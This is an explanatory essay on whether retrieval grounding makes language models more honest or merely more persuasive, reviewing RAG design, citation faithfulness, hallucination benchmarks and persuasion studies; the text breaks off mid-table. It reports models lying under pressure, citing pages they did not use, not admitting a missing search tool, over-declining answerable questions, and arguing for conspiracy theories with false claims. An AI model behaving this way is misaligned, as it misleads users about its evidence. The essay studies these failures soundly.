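# Does retrieval grounding make language models more honest or just more persuasive?

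## How retrieval grounding works, and what honest and persuasive mean here

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. On its own, a model answers questions from what it learned in training. The training text stops at some date and covers obscure subjects thinly, and a reader cannot trace an answer to its source. Retrieval grounding is the usual remedy. Software finds documents relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which answers from them, usually with citations.

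People disagree about what grounding achieves. Some think it makes a model more honest, since its claims rest on evidence that anyone can check. Others think it mostly makes the model more convincing, because a citation gives a wrong answer the same authority as a right one. Both could be true of the same system. Telling the two effects apart takes some knowledge of how the system gets from a question to a cited answer, because the answer is tied to its sources more loosely than it appears to be.

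### From a question to a cited answer

In what is now the standard design, a search step supplies text and the model reads it before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Google's instructions for developers give the example of a user who asks Gemini, "Who won the euro 2024?" The model first judges whether a search would improve the answer. Here it would, so the model writes its own query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". A poor query weakens every later step. Broad questions produce several queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds may lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Even with search switched on, a chatbot answers some questions without retrieving any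 documents. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches when the answer is recent or likely to change and answers directly when it is an established fact.

The search step then has to pick a handful of documents out of millions. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned every passage z into a list of numbers, d(z), and another turned the question x into a list of the same length, q(x). The probability of retrieving a passage depends on how well the two lists line up:

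p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The system kept only the highest-scoring passages. It kept five or ten per question during training, and for the final tests the researchers chose the number by trying different settings on separate development questions. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* still presents this as the standard pipeline, with the lists for the documents computed in advance and stored in a database. The score measures relevance, so a false passage on the right subject can score as high as a true one. Web products have more protection against this. Google's AI answers, for example, draw on its ordinary search ranking, which tries to favour good pages and block spam.

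Next, the system adds the text to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. Lewis and colleagues joined the passage to the question. Anthropic's basic search tool similarly adds whole search results, much of which can be irrelevant. In newer versions, Claude writes a short program to filter the results before they enter the context.

Then the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the 2020 design it worked out, in effect, a separate answer for each passage and averaged:

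p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

That is, the probability of an answer y is its probability given each passage, weighted by the passage's retrieval score and summed over the passages kept. This also let researchers compute which passage the answer relied on, in one variant word by word. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, define RAG more simply, in a way that fits current products better. The model reads the instructions, the question and all the documents together, then answers using all of them. That version doesn't provide a way to compute which passage the answer relied on, so the citations have to come from somewhere else.

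In Google's example, the first sentence of a two-sentence answer gives Spain's 2–1 win over England, and a small record ties characters 0 to 56 of the text to an Al Jazeera page. The second sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, is linked to UEFA's site. Systems choose these links in different ways. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a research feature in which a separate program, the CitationAgent, takes the written report and the gathered documents and works out where citations should go. Google's *AI features and your website* describes models that look for more supporting pages while they generate the response. OpenAI notes that models often consult more pages than they cite. Adding citations late is not improper, and many human authors do it, but a link added this way shows only that the page matches the sentence, not whether the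 sentence came from the page.

### Agents that search again

The process described so far is a single pass, but current systems often make many. Microsoft offers developers three options. The model can forward the question to a search engine and answer from the top results without planning, read the results and decide whether to keep searching, or run an extended investigation across many pages. A model that picks its own next step in this way is an agent. With OpenAI's tool, it can run a search, open a page or look for something within a page, and it refines its queries as it reads. In the agent that *OpenResearcher* (2026) presents, a search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, so an agent that doesn't open the pages works from incomplete text. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), deep research products, which write long reports, increasingly share one loop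 of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

An agent may repeat this loop many times. Anthropic says that finding a single fact takes one to three searches and making a comparison takes ten or more. In its research feature, a lead agent splits the question among subagents, waits for their findings and decides whether to send out more. Deep Search, which Google announced in *AI in Search* in May 2025, can issue hundreds of searches for one report. By searching repeatedly, an agent can discover that its first source was wrong, but it also takes in more sources, good and bad. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of the research feature consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank well in search, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

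### Parametric memory

A model that uses retrieval still has what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues called this parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can draw on this memory without looking anything up, and can still do so when there are documents in the context, because they are just another input to the same calculation. An instruction to use only the documents is also an input, so it makes the model more likely to rely on them alone but doesn't guarantee it.

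The 2020 experiments already showed that the system draws on the model's memory as well as on retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy answers out of passages would score zero there. Some of the correct answers may have been inferred from clues in the passages rather than remembered, but a second observation is clearer evidence of memory. When the model wrote a quiz clue that mentioned Hemingway's novels, its reliance on any particular passage levelled off after the first word of each title. The same generator, given only "The Sun" and no documents, completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

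Yeh and Li ran a sharper test on newer models. They took trivia questions that Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, could answer unaided, and put an unrelated document in its context. The base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, still got 89.4% right. The instruction-tuned version got 1.7% right and declined to answer 97.6%. So whether a model answers from memory depends heavily on how its developers trained it, and a model that tends to decline can leave questions unanswered that it could have got right.

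With a relevant document in view, the tuned model got 90.4% of these questions right, yet its internal state hardly differed from its state with no document at all. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model has already stored. That seems right for easy questions but less convincing for hard ones. Internal shifts were also small there, but the document plainly helped, since the tuned model correctly answered 65.2% of questions it had failed alone. An outside reader cannot tell whether a document helped the model or only confirmed what it had stored, because a correct answer beside a good document looks the same either way.

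Retrieved text sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reports that models were more easily swayed by doctored text about facts that never change than by new text about facts that do change, which is where they most need updating. Such open conflicts are rare in documents from real searches, though, and Augenstein concludes that researchers still poorly understand when models use their context and when they ignore it.

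### Honesty is not accuracy

Asking whether grounding makes a model honest requires a notion of honesty that does not collapse into being right. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that a system can have, for any statement S:

- Truthful: if it states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if it states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if it believes S, then S is true.

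A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is also truthful. An honest system can still state falsehoods in good faith if its beliefs are wrong, and a well-informed system can lie. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the public standard. They argue that it is easier to check a statement against the world than against what a machine "believes", and that a system rewarded for stating a falsehood could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it.

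In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They treat the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie as its belief. They then raise the same fact in a prompt that creates a reason to lie, and record a lie if the model's statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the results still show that a model can learn more facts without becoming more willing to state them truthfully.

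MASK does not carry over directly to grounded systems. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence, which is what retrieval does, because evidence might change the belief they were trying to hold fixed. Citing a source also makes a claim about where an answer's content came from. Honesty for grounded answers therefore has to cover somewhat more than stating what one believes. It requires asserting only what one has grounds for, with confidence that fits those grounds, and reporting them accurately. Evans and colleagues already include part of this, since they want AI systems to be well calibrated and open about the limits of their knowledge.

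Suppose a news site wrongly reports that a bridge opened in 1931, and a model finds the page and answers 1931, citing it as the source. The answer is wrong, but the model has not been dishonest if it had no reason to doubt the page and expressed no more certainty than one news report warrants. Evans and colleagues similarly regard falsehoods that come from misleading sources as probably not negligent. Suppose another model guesses 1932, which happens to be right, and cites a page it did not use. An accuracy test would mark only the second answer correct, even though that model misrepresented the basis for its answer and led readers who trust the citation to rely on a guess.

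Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Abstention is declining to answer, or replying that the evidence does not settle the question. Sycophancy is giving a user's belief more weight than the evidence for it warrants.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished two properties of citations that earlier work had confused. Citation support, which they call correctness, means that the cited page backs the claim. Citation faithfulness means that the page also helped to produce the claim. If the page attached to the lucky guess about the bridge gives 1932, the citation has support but not faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*,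 found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

### Persuasion, and how to count its cost

Persuasion is a change in what readers believe. There is no blame in the word. An answer that talks someone out of a mistake is persuasive, and a true answer that nobody accepts does no good. What matters is whether readers accept the right ones, and discernment is the measure of that:

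discernment = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If readers accept 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, their discernment is 30 percentage points. If citations raise those figures to 95% and 65%, the system has become more persuasive, but discernment has not changed. Google tells developers that citations "build user trust". That trust could grow for correct and wrong answers alike, as in this example, or, preferably, only for correct ones.

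Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and it can only happen when there is a wrong answer to accept. The damage therefore depends on two numbers multiplied together:

false beliefs per 100 questions = wrong answers per 100 questions × share of wrong answers accepted

An abstention adds nothing to the count, since it gives the reader no wrong answer to accept.

Two invented examples show that retrieval can lower or raise the number of false beliefs readers form. In the first, a model without retrieval gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and readers accept half of them, which makes 10 false beliefs. Retrieval cuts the errors to 8, but the citations raise acceptance of wrong answers to 75%, so the total falls to 6. In the second, a better model gives 10 wrong answers without retrieval and readers again accept half, which makes 5 false beliefs. Retrieval again brings the errors to 8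 and acceptance to 75%, so the total rises to 6.

Both examples have the same result with retrieval and differ only in how accurate the model was without it. Retrieval reduces false beliefs when it cuts errors by a larger factor than it raises acceptance. If acceptance rises from 50% to 75%, errors must fall by more than a third for false beliefs to decrease. Retrieval has less to correct when the model already gets most things right from memory.

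The acceptance figure has to come from the errors that remain once retrieval is in use, which may be harder to spot than the ones it removed. The formula also leaves out the true beliefs that readers gain when citations persuade them of correct answers. It doesn't measure honesty either, since a system could reduce false beliefs while misreporting the source of every answer.

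## The case that retrieval makes models more honest

Without documents, a model has to answer an obscure question from memory, and where that memory is incomplete it often produces a plausible but unfounded answer, which researchers call a hallucination. The case for retrieval is that a model with the right page in its context can report what the page says instead of inventing an answer. Readers can then check the claim against the source. A search that finds nothing relevant also gives the model a reason to decline, whereas a gap in its memory is much harder to detect.

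If all this holds, a grounded model has support for its claims and describes that support accurately, which is most of what honesty requires. But most of the evidence concerns accuracy, so the case depends largely on whether more accurate answers are also more honest.

### References as a help to human judges

Lewis and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of knowledge stored in a model's parameters: people can't inspect it, and developers can't easily update it. With retrieval, anyone could read the passages the model retrieved, and developers could update its knowledge by swapping in a different set of documents. Lewis and colleagues also tested whether retrieval made the output more factual. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!*-style clues, which are short factual statements about a given answer. One clue in each pair came from the retrieval system and the other from BART, the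 same kind of generator without retrieval. The evaluators judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's more factual in 7.1%.

The following year, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to use a web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll through pages and quote passages from them. It then wrote an answer from the quoted passages and listed them as references. The training data included about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons, in which people read two answers and chose the better one. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

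The references were mainly meant to help the people comparing answers. Judges may need expertise and their own research to decide whether a technical claim is true, and two of them may well disagree. It is much easier to decide whether a quoted passage supports a claim, and to write clear instructions for doing so. Nakano and colleagues therefore expected the feedback to be more accurate and consistent, and expected a model trained on it to learn to make claims people could verify. Users would also be able to follow up the same sources.

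Nakano and colleagues also warned that their procedure encouraged cherry-picking, and that more capable models would probably make the problem worse. Judges who see only the references the model chose will reward convincing ones, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. One possible remedy was to train models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The researchers did not directly test whether it hallucinated less than GPT-3, because judges found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3 achieved. But WebGPT almost always tried to answer, whereas GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.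 In one failure the researchers highlighted, WebGPT relied on a poor source it had found and told the user that the power of thought can make a wish come true, when declining to answer would have been better.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), read pages from Google Search and wrote a short answer followed by a supporting quote. Software restricted the model's output so that the quote had to match the page word for word. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions met both criteria on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

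GopherCite also provides some of the best early evidence that grounding can help a system abstain. Menick and colleagues used a reward model to score each answer together with its quote, and the system replied "I don't know" when the score was too low. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the pass rates on the rest to about 90% and 80%. However, the judgment came from the reward model, not the model that wrote the answer.

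GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA than before because, as Menick and colleagues wrote, "not all claims supported by evidence are true". For example, a page about a fictional world can support a statement that is false in the real world. GopherCite also wrote its answer before the quote, and its developers did not try to ensure that the quote reflected how the model had arrived at the answer.

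In May 2024, Google's blog post *AI Overviews* brought this argument to the general public. It defended the AI-written summaries of that name in Google's search results after users had shared some absurd ones. Google said the summaries generally don't hallucinate as other products might, because they show only information that top search results back up. It blamed most errors on misread queries, misread nuances of language or a shortage of good pages. For instance, when someone asked how many rocks to eat, there was almost nothing serious on the subject, and the overview linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google offered this as an example of a summary that was faithful to its source, but it also shows that a faithful summary can still be wrong. The post gave no error rate and said only that accuracy was on a par with featured snippets, an older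 feature that shows extracts from web pages.

### Accuracy with and without search

News from the same day is a good test of what search adds, because a model can't have learned it in training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they had Gemini 3 Flash turn the top stories from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services into 150 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five options and was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quote.

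Gemini 3 Flash itself got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. The researchers then switched search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell by 31 points (GPT-5) to 46 points (Grok 4). The chatbots still answered 51–61% correctly, well above the 20% expected from random guessing, because many stories were new developments in events already covered in the models' training data.

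Multiple choice raises the scores above what they would be in ordinary use, because a chatbot can rule options out. Suzgun and colleagues compared multiple choice with free response on a single day's questions from April, and average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, from 86.9% to around 70%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22. The questions in the main test also had sound premises, and accuracy dropped much further in a separate experiment with false ones. Even so, 31 to 46 points is a very large effect, and it is hard to see how a model without search could close that gap.

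Search helps less when the hard part of a question isn't finding information. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, many of which no web page answers directly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on it without tools and 64.7% with them, according to the summary page *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The tools included running code as well as searching, so the gain can't all be attributed to search. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam to stop the model from looking up the answers.

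How much a model gains from retrieval also depends on how well it answers from memory. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the journalism group Hacks/Hackers reported three models' scores on two tests, one answered from memory and one with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The tests used different questions, so the differences don't measure the effect of search exactly, but the difference was largest for the model with the lowest score from memory.

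*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison for the question of honesty because it also checks the sources. The researchers held three-turn conversations with models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, they told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge looked up and read each source. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, a whole response counted as hallucinated if it used an invented software package or function. The table shows two models' hallucination rates with and without search.

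| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Both models hallucinated much less with search on average, though GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law and Claude slightly worse in programming. The rates without search probably exaggerate the problem, because a model that has to cite papers from memory is more likely to make some up. A true claim with the wrong reference also counts as a hallucination here, but that is reasonable for a test of honesty, since citing a source that doesn't contain the claim misrepresents the grounds for it.

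On the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues measured bad references separately from content that the source didn't support. With search, the share of claims with bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Search was much less effective at ensuring that the source supported the content. Those failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, so they could cite a real paper correctly and still guess at its contents. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read online.

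These models are from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better ones, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current error rates. The pattern is more likely to last, because a model can find the right paper without reading it.

### From accuracy to honesty

The news test gives the strongest evidence that search improves accuracy, but its scores don't measure honesty. A chatbot got the same credit for a correct option whether it had found the answer, worked it out or guessed, and no matter how certain it sounded. The chatbots that cited sources more often also weren't clearly more accurate. Suzgun and colleagues told all the chatbots to cite their sources, and GPT-5 did so in 97.8% of its responses but came fifth for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro came third and cited least often, in 84.7% of responses. The rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, which is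 indistinguishable from zero with only six chatbots.

Three language models sorted all of the chatbots' 1,497 errors into eight types, by majority vote where they disagreed. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had failed to retrieve anything sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic but with different details, which Suzgun and colleagues call source divergence. These two types make up 71.5% of the errors. Chatbots misread a correct source in only 3.3% of cases and overrode retrieved evidence with their own reasoning or prior beliefs in 8.2%. Most of the rest were badly formatted answers or facts attached to the wrong person, place or organisation.

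This supports the argument that evidence replaces guesswork, since a chatbot that found the right page usually gave the right answer. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the three models that classified the errors agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of them. "Retrieval" here also includes the chatbot's own work, such as writing the query and choosing which result to trust, so the search engine isn't responsible for all 71.5%.

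In one example of source divergence, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, while English-language maritime reports put it at 10–12%. The search ranked an English source higher, and the chatbot's answer matched that source but was wrong for the question. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" and don't consider them hallucinations in the usual sense, because the chatbot made nothing up.

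Whether the answer was dishonest depends on how the chatbot presented it. "English maritime reports put the share at 10–12%" would be an honest reply, because the chatbot has evidence for the figure and describes that evidence accurately. Attributing the figure to the BBC article would not be honest. A multiple-choice test marks both replies as wrong, so for errors of this kind, accuracy scores may make chatbots look less honest than they are.

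Failed retrieval raises the opposite worry, because a chatbot that has found nothing relevant should usually abstain. In the 581 errors of this type, chatbots lacked adequate evidence and failed to give the right answer. But the main test had no option for insufficient information, and the scoring counted a response without a readable choice as wrong, so declining could only hurt a chatbot's score. The results therefore can't show whether chatbots recognise when they lack adequate evidence.

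The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of a simpler version of this. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The testers count how often its final message fails to acknowledge that the tool was missing. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so the rates in those products may differ. Neither model had the tool, so the gap must come from differences between the models. Developers can make models better at admitting that a search failed, but giving a model a search tool isn't enough to do this.

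A more qualified view still holds, that a grounded answer is only as good as what was retrieved. For example, all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, even though they wrote it fluently. Accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, against 88.9–91.3% for the other five BBC services. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. The gap may be smaller for users in India, because the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which could have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also carried more local stories, which are harder to find in any language, but Suzgun and colleagues conclude that this explains only part of the gap.

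Publishers also affect what a chatbot can retrieve. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, which may be why Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, while Grok 4 did so in 28.5% of its responses. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly by finding the same facts elsewhere. That works well when many outlets report a detail the same way, but badly for a figure like the mariners' 7%, where the substitute source may be respectable and the reader has no reason to suspect that another report gave a different number.

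## The case that retrieval makes models more persuasive

A citation suggests that someone has checked a claim, even to a reader who never opens the source. Retrieved documents also give a model names, dates and figures to put in its answer, and specific facts persuade people. Neither effect depends on the answer being right, so retrieval could make wrong answers as well as right ones more convincing.

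There is strong evidence that facts persuade, but much less evidence that citations do. The main experiments on AI and persuasion don't compare the same model with and without retrieval.

### Useful-looking answers with poor citations

The worry goes back to the first search engines that wrote answers with links. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four of them in February and March of that year. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators first rated each answer's fluency and helpfulness on five-point scales, then checked its citations against the cited pages.

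The answers averaged 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness. But the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to.

| Engine | Usefulness rating (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
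| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating. The correlation between the two measures was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines, whose ratings differed by at most 0.28 of a point.

Liu and colleagues also offer a fairly mundane explanation. An engine that copies closely from its sources will cite them accurately, but the copied text may not answer the question. For example, when the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution.

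The audit shows that an answer can seem helpful while its citations are poor, but not that the citations made it seem helpful. If anything, YouChat is evidence against that, because it often gave no citation at all and still got the highest rating.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

Experiments on politics provide better evidence that facts persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

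Presenting facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had worried about, added less than half a point.

However, some models became less accurate when they used more facts. The share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 78% with the other strategies and 62% with the facts strategy. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

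The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

It is uncertain how far this applies to retrieval, because Hackenburg and colleagues describe web search only for the model that checked the claims, not for the models that tried to persuade people. A model arguing from memory may start inventing facts when it runs out of real ones, whereas a model with documents can keep finding more. Retrieval might therefore make a chatbot at least as persuasive without the same fall in accuracy.

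*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers did.

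Most of the AI's advantage on political issues seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

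Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. This is probably the best support for the idea that factual claims persuade whether or not they are true, although the researchers did not assign true and false claims at random.

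As in the earlier study, the researchers mention web search only as a way of checking claims, so this is indirect evidence about retrieval. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so an AI label can't explain the result. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In both studies the researchers told the models to persuade, which is not what most people ask of a search assistant. But chatbots use many of the same techniques without that instruction. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. All but three of 7,657 AI replies contained at least one persuasive technique. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the replies, compared with 22.6% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The near-universal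 rate isn't very informative, because the list of 40 techniques is broad enough to include encouragement. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### AI summaries and source displays

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested a setting closer to everyday searching by showing 2,004 people mock pages of search results on debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and a control group saw pages without one. People who saw a summary had attitudes closer to the side the summary stressed than people in the control group did. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, which is fairly small. Summaries about harms also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but for summaries about benefits,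 these effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

A summary can shift attitudes in either direction just by changing its emphasis, which is worrying. But both summaries can be accurate, because a treatment or product can have both benefits and harms. The experiment also tests the effect of adding a summary to a page of results, not of giving a model documents.

Only one of these studies isolates the display of sources. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people in the United States use a chatbot to research a short essay. The topics were social media regulation, editing genes that people pass on to their children, and universal health care. There were five conditions:

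- no visible sources
- a list of sources that users could expand
- cards that appeared when users hovered over a citation
- a list at the foot of each answer
- a sidebar that lined up each source with its citation

Only the sidebar design significantly increased agreement with the topic's claim compared with showing no sources. People rarely clicked through to the sources in any design. This fits the idea that a visible source can persuade people who haven't read it.

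The chatbot searched the web in all five conditions, including the one with no visible sources. The experiment can therefore show how displaying sources affects belief, but not how retrieval itself does.

The sidebar result is also fragile. He and Liu let the effect vary with the number of citations, so the coefficient of 1.89 appears to describe a sidebar with no citations. The estimated effect shrinks by 0.06 with each citation and would reach zero at about 30, although that trend was not statistically significant. With four designs and nine outcomes to compare, a single result at the usual 5% threshold could easily be chance. Participants who agreed with the topic's claim didn't necessarily agree with the chatbot, since an answer could have argued against the claim or given both sides.

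### Persuading people with good evidence

Someone who thinks retrieval makes models more honest can accept most of these findings. A doctor who shows a patient the results of a good trial is trying to persuade, and a patient who changes their mind because of those results has responded sensibly. If retrieval makes a chatbot more convincing by supplying true and relevant evidence, the chatbot is doing what an honest adviser does.

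Experiments on conspiracy theories support this reply. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans, nearly all of whom leaned towards believing a theory they had named. In the first experiment, GPT-4 argued against the theory with reasons and evidence, and average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

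| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI presents no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference. The experiment could detect only differences larger than about half the original effect, so an AI's manner or apparent neutrality could still make a smaller contribution. Still, clever rhetoric or deference to a machine seems unlikely to be the main explanation for these results.

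In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something unrelated. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons for believing the theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This matters for search products, which often give only one answer.

Citing sources and experts was also associated with larger drops in belief, separately from the factual rebuttals. But the researchers didn't vary citations alone, and the instruction to avoid evidence removed both facts and sources. It is therefore unclear whether citing a source for a fact reduces belief more than stating the fact alone.

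The reply depends on the evidence being true and fairly chosen. In these conversations the model was usually arguing against something false, so the facts supported its case. Critics who say retrieval mainly makes models persuasive need to show that it increases acceptance of wrong answers at least as much as acceptance of right ones, leaving people no better at telling them apart. If acceptance of right answers increased more, the extra persuasion would mostly be a good thing.

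### Whether false conclusions gain as much

The most direct test measured persuasion but did not compare models with and without retrieval. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

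Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. The researchers first used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed, then the standard version, and then the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
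|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
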